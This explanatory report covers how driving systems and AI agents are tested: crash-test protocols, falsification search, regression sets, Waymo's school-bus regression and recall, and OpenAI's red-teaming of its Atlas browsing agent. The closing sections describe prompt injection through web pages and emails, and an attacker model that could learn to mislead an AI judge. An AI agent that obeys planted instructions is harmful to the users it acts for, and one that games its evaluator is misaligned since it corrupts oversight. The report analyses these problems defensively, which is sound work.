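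When the test car approaches a stationary car at 60 km/h, green means no impact, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20, brown up to 30, and red anything faster. In tests where a car turns or crosses at a junction, any impact is red. The laboratory allows a tolerance of 2 km/h when it compares a result with the prediction.

A few random checks can miss local errors. If a tenth of the predictions for one situation were wrong, three checks would miss all of them about 73% of the time, though the laboratory would almost certainly notice if a tenth were wrong everywhere. To allow for bad luck, the protocol lets the manufacturer pay for two more runs after a mismatch, and the car passes if both match the prediction. A car that performs as predicted in 80% of runs would therefore pass a check about 93% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8²).

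Under the Euro NCAP protocol, the laboratory runs the standard tests with one randomly chosen variation per situation, as long as the manufacturer has claimed the car can handle it. If the car does worse than predicted, the laboratory repeats the test without the variation and drops the variation from the remaining tests for that situation. The manufacturer can pay for the two extra runs only when a test without a variation goes wrong. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the details. In one variation the pedestrian moves at 8 km/h instead of 5, and in another starts 3 m from the point of impact instead of 4 m. Other layouts add a dark parked SUV, a row of bollards or a lamp post 23 cm thick, but the laboratory runs these only on request.

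Euro NCAP separately grades systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible, under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). A car can earn up to 100 points for the assistance it gives and up to 100 for keeping the driver engaged, but only the lower score counts. It can earn up to 100 more for handling emergencies, such as a blocked sensor, an unresponsive driver or an imminent collision. A car that scores 90, 70 and 75 gets 70 + 75 = 145 points, which is "Good". "Very Good" starts at 160 and the lowest grade, "Entry", at 100.

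These grades can be compared between cars, but they aren't failure rates. The assistance score includes tests with stationary, braking and cutting-in vehicles, and good steering can offset poor braking behind motorcycles in that score. Ten of the points for driver engagement depend on the system's name, and a name that includes a word such as "assist" earns all ten.

### Approval rules

Many countries, though not the United States or Canada, require a new car model to pass approval tests before it can be sold. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's intervention. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised these systems' top speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), which also lists later changes.

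The regulation lists eight kinds of track test, one of which applies only to systems that can change lanes. The others include following a vehicle that brakes hard, reacting to a vehicle that cuts in, and not making an emergency stop for a manhole cover. The regulation sets some values, such as a pedestrian's crossing speed of 5 km/h, but the approval authority chooses most of the speeds, distances and road curves and can add tests. Two authorities could therefore test the same system on different scenarios. The system has to meet the requirements for every combination of values within its operating range, and a falsification search is designed to disprove this kind of claim.

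The authority must include difficult scenarios and some in which a collision is unavoidable. In one of the regulation's two methods for grading cut-ins, a scenario is avoidable if braking at less than 5 m/s² prevents a collision, unavoidable if even 7.6 m/s² doesn't, and difficult otherwise. Suppose a vehicle cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower than the tested car. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs a gap of 10 m at 5 m/s² and 6.6 m at 7.6 m/s², so gaps between 6.6 and 10 m are difficult. This is a simple version of the solvability check described earlier. Collisions are allowed in the unavoidable scenarios, but the manufacturer must show that the system doesn't change its control strategy unreasonably in them.

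The newest UN rules, which cover systems that do all of the driving, rely less on fixed tests. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The manufacturer must have an audited process for managing safety, show that its simulators are credible, and monitor its vehicles after sale.

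GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports on the forum's March session and explains that the rules depend more on these processes and on a *safety case* than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. A manufacturer could include falsification search results in it, but safety cases built on different searches would be much harder to compare than Euro NCAP grades.

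The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered Regulation 185, to member countries on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it is not yet in force. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles similarly supplement tests with the manufacturer's safety documentation.

### A research benchmark

NeuroNCAP, the benchmark on which SparseDrive improved so much, measures collision rates and has no pass mark. Theocharous and colleagues used its default of 100 random variations of each set-up, so their 2,000 runs per network imply 20 set-ups.

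Two thousand runs from 20 set-ups provide less information than 2,000 unrelated scenarios. A network that can't handle one set-up will probably fail in most of its 100 variations. Each set-up can add up to 5 percentage points to the overall collision rate, so fixing a single weakness can change the result noticeably.

### How fixed suites lose value

A suite stops being useful for comparison when strong systems pass nearly all of it. On the standard validation set of nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, Theocharous and colleagues found that only 1.01% of UniAD's three-second plans, and even fewer of SparseDrive's, ended in a collision. On NeuroNCAP, which reconstructs streets from the same collection, both networks crashed in more than half of their runs. These rates measure different things, because NeuroNCAP stages dangerous encounters and lets errors build up. But a developer who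 saw only the nuScenes results would have had little reason to expect so many crashes in emergencies.

A nearly perfect score can also lead a developer to choose the wrong version. Training on dangerous scenes made SparseDrive slightly worse on nuScenes but almost halved its collisions on NeuroNCAP, so a developer choosing by the nuScenes score would have rejected the version with fewer collisions.

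When developers repeatedly use a suite to choose between versions, the chosen version's score can also overstate its performance, even if nobody trains on the tests. Suppose 20 versions of a system each handle 90% of all possible scenarios, but each fails in different ones. On a fixed suite of 200 tests, their scores will differ by chance, and the best will pass about 94%. If the developer keeps that version and tests it on 200 new scenarios, it will pass about 90%.

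Training against a known set of tests helps more on those tests than on others. In SAGE's cross-test, training with CAT's attacks helped only about half as much against attacks from other generators as against CAT's own.

Manufacturers can prepare for Euro NCAP in the same way, since the grids and even the positions of the bollards are public. Checking random cells discourages them from preparing for just a few, but they can still prepare for the whole grid. That isn't necessarily bad, because braking for a pedestrian in every cell is a useful ability. It is a problem if the car brakes for the standard dummy at the standard distances but does much worse with real people.

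Test cases can also leak into training. Theocharous and colleagues guarded against this by putting all scenarios made from one street recording in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, they could have trained the network on one version of a street and tested it on a slightly different one.

The paper calls NeuroNCAP an independent test because it uses different software to reconstruct the streets. But NeuroNCAP and the paper's training scenarios both came from nuScenes, and the paper doesn't say whether any of its 53 source recordings are also in NeuroNCAP. If some are, SparseDrive may have trained on streets where it was later tested. That overlap alone wouldn't explain SparseDrive's improvement, since UniAD trained on scenarios from the same source and hardly improved.

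### Why search results are hard to compare

A falsification search avoids some of these problems because it can generate new tests whenever the system changes. But its results also depend on choices unrelated to the system, such as the input format, which made a large difference in the steam condenser test. A developer who changed the input format between two versions of the system could mistake the effect for an improvement in the system.

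Results also depend on the search budget, including whether the search stops at its first failure or continues for 1,000 runs. Once a guided search has found a failure, it tends to test similar scenarios, so one fault can produce a hundred counterexamples. Grouping similar failures reduces this repetition, but the number of groups depends on how similar two failures must be to count as one.

Even with identical settings, two versions of a system face different tests. Each search uses the scores from earlier runs to choose what to test next, so after the first few runs one search may be testing wet roads while the other is testing junctions. The two failure counts are not directly comparable, because each comes from a different set of tests chosen to expose that version's weaknesses.

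A counterexample also stops being a fair test once the developer has trained on it. If the system passes, it may have learned only that scenario, like the humanoid that passed every test it had previously failed but still fell from other starting positions.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer runs versions A and B of a driving system on the same 200 fixed tests, then searches each version for failures using the same method and budget.

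| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests passed, out of 200 | 180 | 190 |
| Counterexamples in the first 250 searched runs | 10 | 0 |
| Counterexamples in all 1,000 searched runs | 40 | 120 |

Version B passes more fixed tests than version A but has three times as many counterexamples. A's failures have many causes, such as braking late on wet roads and misjudging cyclists at junctions. All 120 of B's come from not detecting pedestrians when the sun is low. The search first found this fault after about 300 runs and used much of its remaining budget on similar scenarios. If the developer had stopped at 250 runs, B would have had fewer counterexamples than A.

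Each counterexample proves a fault, at least in the simulator, so the developer can conclude that both versions have faults. If the fixed suite has no tests with low sun, B's fault also shows a gap in the suite. But the results don't show that B fails in 12% of ordinary drives, or that it is less safe than A. Which version is safer depends on how often each kind of failure would occur in real use. The two possibilities below are both consistent with the results above.

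| Failures per 100,000 real drives | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| If pedestrians rarely cross in low sun | 40 | 10 |
| If they often do | 40 | 100 |

The fixed tests don't settle the question either, because their mix of scenarios may not match real driving. Even on this kind of test, B's advantage could be luck. A failed 20 tests and B failed 10. If B fixed 10 of A's failures and caused no new ones, two equally good versions would differ this clearly only about 0.2% of the time. But B may have fixed all 20 and failed 10 tests that A passed. In that case, a gap of this size would arise by chance about 10% of the time, and the developer would have 10 new failures to investigate. Comparing the versions test by test is therefore more informative than comparing their totals.

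The developer can learn more by running each version on the other's counterexamples. If A also fails in most of B's 120 low-sun scenarios, A already had the fault and the search on A missed it. If A passes them, the changes made for B probably introduced the fault. This still doesn't show which version is safer overall, because the searches selected scenarios that were difficult rather than common.

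### Using both

A developer can combine the strengths of the two approaches by keeping four kinds of test separate.

| Tests | Source | Used for training? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training failures | Some of the counterexamples from each search | Yes | Repair known faults |
| Regression set | The other counterexamples, kept unchanged | Never | Detect old faults that return |
| Operating sample | Random scenarios from the operating distribution | Never | Estimate failure rates and compare versions |
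| Fresh search | A new search on each version | Only after the results are recorded | Find new faults |

#### The regression set

A *regression* is a fault that appears in something that used to work, and a regression set consists of tests that guard against known faults. If the search produced 120 variations of the low-sun failure, it is better to divide them between training and the regression set by location, training on failures from some streets and testing on those from others. If the system then passes the tests, it has learned something that works on more than one street. With a random split, almost every test scenario would have a near copy in training. Putting all 120 in the regression set would avoid this but give the system no practice with the fault.

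After that, the developer can add new failures to the set but must not remove old ones because they seem easy or move them into training. The researchers who retrained squeezeDet noticed that retraining had made it slightly worse on earlier failures only because they had kept test images from each round. The developer should also record the simulator version and random seeds, and run each test several times in case the results vary between runs. If the simulator changes, the developer should rerun the old system on the set too, so that the effect of the simulator change isn't mistaken for progress.

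A regression set is biased against the versions that produced it. If it contains only version A's counterexamples, A failed all of them by definition, and almost any other version will look better. In a flaky simulator, even A may pass some of them when rerun. For a fairer comparison, the developer can rerun A and include equal numbers of failures from A and the version being compared with it. Like any fixed suite, the set also loses value as later versions learn to pass it, though it can still catch an old fault that returns.

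#### The operating sample

Random scenarios from the operating distribution can show which version is safer, which the search did not. In 30,000 simulated drives per version, A would fail about 12 times. B would fail about 3 times if low-sun crossings were rare, or about 30 times if they were common. A split of 12 to 3 would be fairly good evidence that B is safer, since two equally safe versions would differ by at least that much only about 3.5% of the time. If a version had no failures, the 3/N rule would put its failure rate below about one in 10,000.

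Running both versions on the same 30,000 scenarios makes the comparison more precise, because neither can get an easier set by luck. But if the developer studies the failures and fixes them, the sample becomes training data and no longer gives a fair estimate for later versions. The developer then has to draw new scenarios from the same distribution and rerun the old version on them. This takes computing time but no new road tests, as long as the distribution still matches real use.

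#### The fresh search

Each new version also needs its own search, because the regression set contains only faults that earlier searches found. Results are most comparable when every version is tested with the same scenario space, score, search method and number of runs, and each search starts without the previous version's failures. Starting from those failures is a quick way to check whether a repair worked, but it biases the search toward old weaknesses and may cause it to miss new ones.

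One search per version isn't enough, because a lucky early run can change the result. ARCH-COMP gives each tool ten searches per rule, and a developer can do the same for each version, recording how many searches find a failure and how many runs they take. Suppose all ten searches find a failure in version A, after a median of 80 runs, while only four find one in version B within 1,000 runs. Failures in B are then harder to find with that search method, but a different method might still find them easily.

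## How developers of deployed systems use the loop

Most of the systems discussed so far were research prototypes. Companies that operate driverless cars and software agents use similar loops, but they tend to describe these loops without publishing the failure counts that would show how well the loops work.

### Waymo's two loops

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes three programs in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo makes all three by adapting one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model, to each job. It then trains a smaller network to imitate each adapted version, because the large versions are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles.

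In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. The outer loop starts from real trips:

1. The Critic goes through recordings of driverless trips and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates a better way to handle each flagged event and adds it to the Driver's training data.
3. The improved Driver runs in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.
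4. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

The second step provides an example of what the car should have done, which a failing trajectory lacks. Waymo doesn't explain how it produces these examples. For the fourth step, Waymo (2025) has published its release criteria and says it already uses them.

The outer loop looks for failures that have already happened on the road, whereas falsification looks for ones that haven't happened yet. Waymo does use the Simulator to test the Driver in possible collisions, bad weather and complicated junctions. But it doesn't say how it chooses these scenarios, whether earlier results guide the choice, or how many the Driver fails.

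Building all three programs from one network could make them fail in the same situations. If the network represents a situation incorrectly, the Driver may handle it badly, the Simulator may portray it wrongly and the Critic may not flag it. Waymo reduces this risk by having the network also output explicit objects and road layouts, which other software can check. A separate program in the car also checks each planned path.

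In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator based on Google DeepMind's video model Genie 3. It generates camera images and lidar measurements. Engineers can change the tested car's route, rearrange the road and other traffic, or describe the weather or a whole scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a vehicle driving the wrong way. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

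This allows Waymo to test conditions that its cars have never encountered, although a person or program still has to specify them. The announcement gives no figures for the model's accuracy. It reports nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and billions in simulation, but these totals don't show how varied the scenarios were or how many faults they revealed. Waymo also reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that figure covers the whole service, so it can't show how much the loop contributed.

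### The school-bus fault

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes one cause. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

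The fault was a regression, caused by a change to one part of the software that affected another. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would have missed many of these failures. The rule must require the car to stay stopped until the bus turns off its red lights and retracts its stop arm, which the "until" operator expresses.

Waymo found the fault through on-road monitoring, which picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past it. In October, its engineers noticed that such events had become more common and identified the cause. This resembles the first step of the outer loop, although the recall report doesn't mention the Critic.

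Other people were finding cases too. On 17 October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, opened an investigation because of media reports that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The incident also prompted the Austin school district to check video from cameras on its own buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district learned of violations there only from the video, because its bus drivers had not reported any.

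### After the software change

Waymo updated the software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that it no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one case, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours, but Waymo did not agree, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo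 Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Waymo was still installing the correction until 17 November, so some of those five cars may not have had it. That can't explain the incidents after that date. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January.

One of them happened on 12 January and had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus. The car then prompted a remote human assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

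In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation to determine whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA states that most of the incidents reported during its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. The correction therefore did not end the violations. They did not necessarily become more frequent, because the period after the correction was much longer and more people were looking for violations by then.

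Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but citations don't capture every violation. The safety researcher Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that violations probably go unrecorded where buses have no cameras. Schools are also closed for part of that period.

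Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met, whether or not they committed any violations. If Waymo's cars had met 3,000 stopped buses without a violation, and the conditions of the 3/N rule held, the rule would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered.

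### What simulation contributed

The recall report says that Waymo released the correction after "successful validation", but it doesn't describe the tests or mention simulation. Waymo probably tested the correction in the Simulator, since it says that it tests improvements there, but the report doesn't state which bus scenarios Waymo ran or what counted as a pass.

It's also unclear why testing before the September release did not stop the fault from reaching the road. There are at least four possibilities:

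- The tests had no scenario in which the car waited long enough beside a bus.
- They had one, but the simulated bus or traffic did not trigger the wrong prediction.
- The car drove on in simulation, but the Critic or the safety rule did not count this as a failure.
- Waymo saw the failure but judged it too rare or too minor to delay the release.

Each would need a different fix. For example, more scenarios would solve the first problem but not the third, because the new runs would get the same wrong verdict.

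In December 2025, NHTSA asked for information that could settle this. The request covers all tests and simulations related to the school-bus incidents, including the criteria and results, and every relevant software change since March 2020. The answers may not become public. Waymo left answers blank in the public copy of its reply to a separate NHTSA investigation.

The school district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for tests with two cars in December. Waymo said it had collected data with the district on different light patterns and conditions, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Such data could help if the cars sometimes failed to recognise a bus's signals, or if the Simulator reproduced those signals inaccurately. The recall report attributes the fault only to the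 change in prediction, so Waymo may have been testing for a different cause.

Another limit is that no search can find the failure in the January incident if the simulation covers only the driving software and assumes that remote assistants always answer correctly. The tester has to treat the assistant as part of the system and let the search try different answers, including wrong and late ones. Rerunning the September failures wouldn't help, since the corrected software could pass all of them and still act on a wrong answer.

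### From fleet reports to simulated tests

Waymo's outer loop turns each failure on the road into training data. A car company can also turn one failure into many simulated variants, as the scenario-writing tools described earlier do with police reports. In November 2026, Bosch described a way to automate this with BoschDreams-7V, the seven-camera video model.

The process starts with a *ticket*, a report that a car's automated system disengaged or met an unusual situation. An AI agent reads the ticket and finds recordings of similar drives. It then edits the positions and movements of the traffic to create variants, such as a hidden pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in sharply. After the agent checks that the movements are physically plausible, the video model renders what the seven cameras would see. Developers can retrain the driving system on these variants or keep them as pass/fail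 regression tests. Jiang and colleagues say this requires no human labelling.

Their measurements cover the video model, not the whole process.

| Part of the process | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rendering seven camera views | Image quality measured on 600 recorded scenes kept out of training; speed also measured |
| Turning tickets into variants | Described, with no results |
| Retraining and regression tests on the variants | Described, with no results |
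| Letting the agent search for new failures by itself | Planned |

The paper doesn't report how many tickets the agent has processed, how often it interpreted them correctly or whether the original failure recurred in its variants. It also doesn't compare a driving system before and after retraining. Jiang and colleagues say that systems trained on generated video must pass a final test on recorded drives kept out of training, but they give no results for that test.

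Developers can use the model's measured speed to estimate how long a search would take. At low resolution, the model generates 10.85 images per second for each camera, slightly faster than the cameras record. A search with 4,000 runs of 30 seconds would take about 31 hours if the runs were done one after another. At high resolution, the rate falls to 2.03 images per second, and the same search would take about a week. Low resolution is therefore the practical choice for a broad search. Developers could then rerun only the failures at high resolution, though this would miss failures that appear only in the sharper images.

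The timing of the simulation may also change the results. The model generates video in 0.8-second blocks, so the driving system can send new commands only every 0.8 seconds, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels 16 m. If an obstacle appears just after a command, the simulated car may hit it even though a real car would have reacted sooner. Jiang and colleagues also list heavy tyre spray, glare on wet roads and collisions between several objects as difficult for the model. A driving system may well fail in these conditions, so a ticket about one of them might produce misleading variants.

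### A browsing agent and its attacker

OpenAI uses a similar loop for the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, which reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. An attacker may put instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's request. This attack is called *prompt injection*.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for such attacks before criminals find them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to act as the attacker. The attacker sends malicious content to a simulator, which runs the browsing agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise its attempt, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version.

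The record gives the attacker more information than a pass/fail result. Like a robustness score, it can show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over real attackers because people outside the company can't see the agent's full reasoning.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that still work. Some attacks reveal weaknesses elsewhere, so the company changes its monitoring, the agent's standing instructions or other safeguards. Attacks observed in real use can enter the same loop. In December 2025, OpenAI released a security update after the attacker found a new class of attacks, and gave all Atlas users a retrained agent.

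OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. Some led the agent through tens or even hundreds of harmful steps. But OpenAI doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after retraining, or how it judges success. Keeping the attacks secret is sensible, but OpenAI could publish success rates without revealing much about how the attacks work.

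Two other measurements would help show whether the retraining worked. One is the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, because an agent that ignores every instruction in an email is harder to trick but less useful. The other is its resistance to attacks from a different source, because the agent may have overfitted to its developer's attacker, just as driving policies can overfit to one generator.

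### Scenarios made of text

Coverage measures based on distance are of little use for emails. A tester can divide the distance to an obstacle into equal intervals and spread tests evenly among them, but can't do the same with all possible emails, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. A language model can search the possible emails because it can propose text that makes sense, whereas random changes to the letters would mostly produce nonsense.

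An agent's operating distribution is also less stable than a car's, because attackers repeat whatever works against the agent and abandon what doesn't. Low sun doesn't become more common because a car handles it badly. A failure rate measured on last month's emails may therefore not apply to next month's. OpenAI doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved, partly because attackers adapt.

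Text is in some ways easier to simulate than images, because the simulator can show the agent exactly the same words as a real email. But it still has to imitate the websites and accounts that the agent uses. Language models also often respond differently to the same text, so each test needs more than one run, as it does in a flaky driving simulator.

The hardest part may be defining the safety property. A program can check some rules exactly, such as a ban on sending messages to addresses the user never approved. Other rules depend on what the user wanted. Forwarding a document in response to an emailed request is wrong if the user asked only for a summary of the email, but may be right if the user told the agent to deal with it. OpenAI advises users against broad requests like the second one because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

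A developer can ask another language model to judge these cases, but the judge will make mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempted attacks really succeed. A judge that detects nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 will report about 29 successes, of which about 20 are false. As the agent improves, fewer attacks succeed, so false reports make up a growing share of the counterexamples. Training on these false reports could teach the agent to refuse harmless requests.

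A guided search makes this worse. If the attacker earns a reward whenever the judge reports a success, it can learn to produce cases that mislead the judge instead of the agent. It is also dangerous for the judge to miss a real success, because the attacker then gets no reward and doesn't learn to find similar cases. Waymo's Critic could cause the same problems in driving, since it is also a learned model that helps decide what the Driver trains on.

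Developers can limit these errors by using exact checks on the agent's actions wherever possible and having people review a sample of the judge's verdicts. The sample should include runs that the judge passed, because reviewing only the reported failures would not reveal any failures the judge missed.
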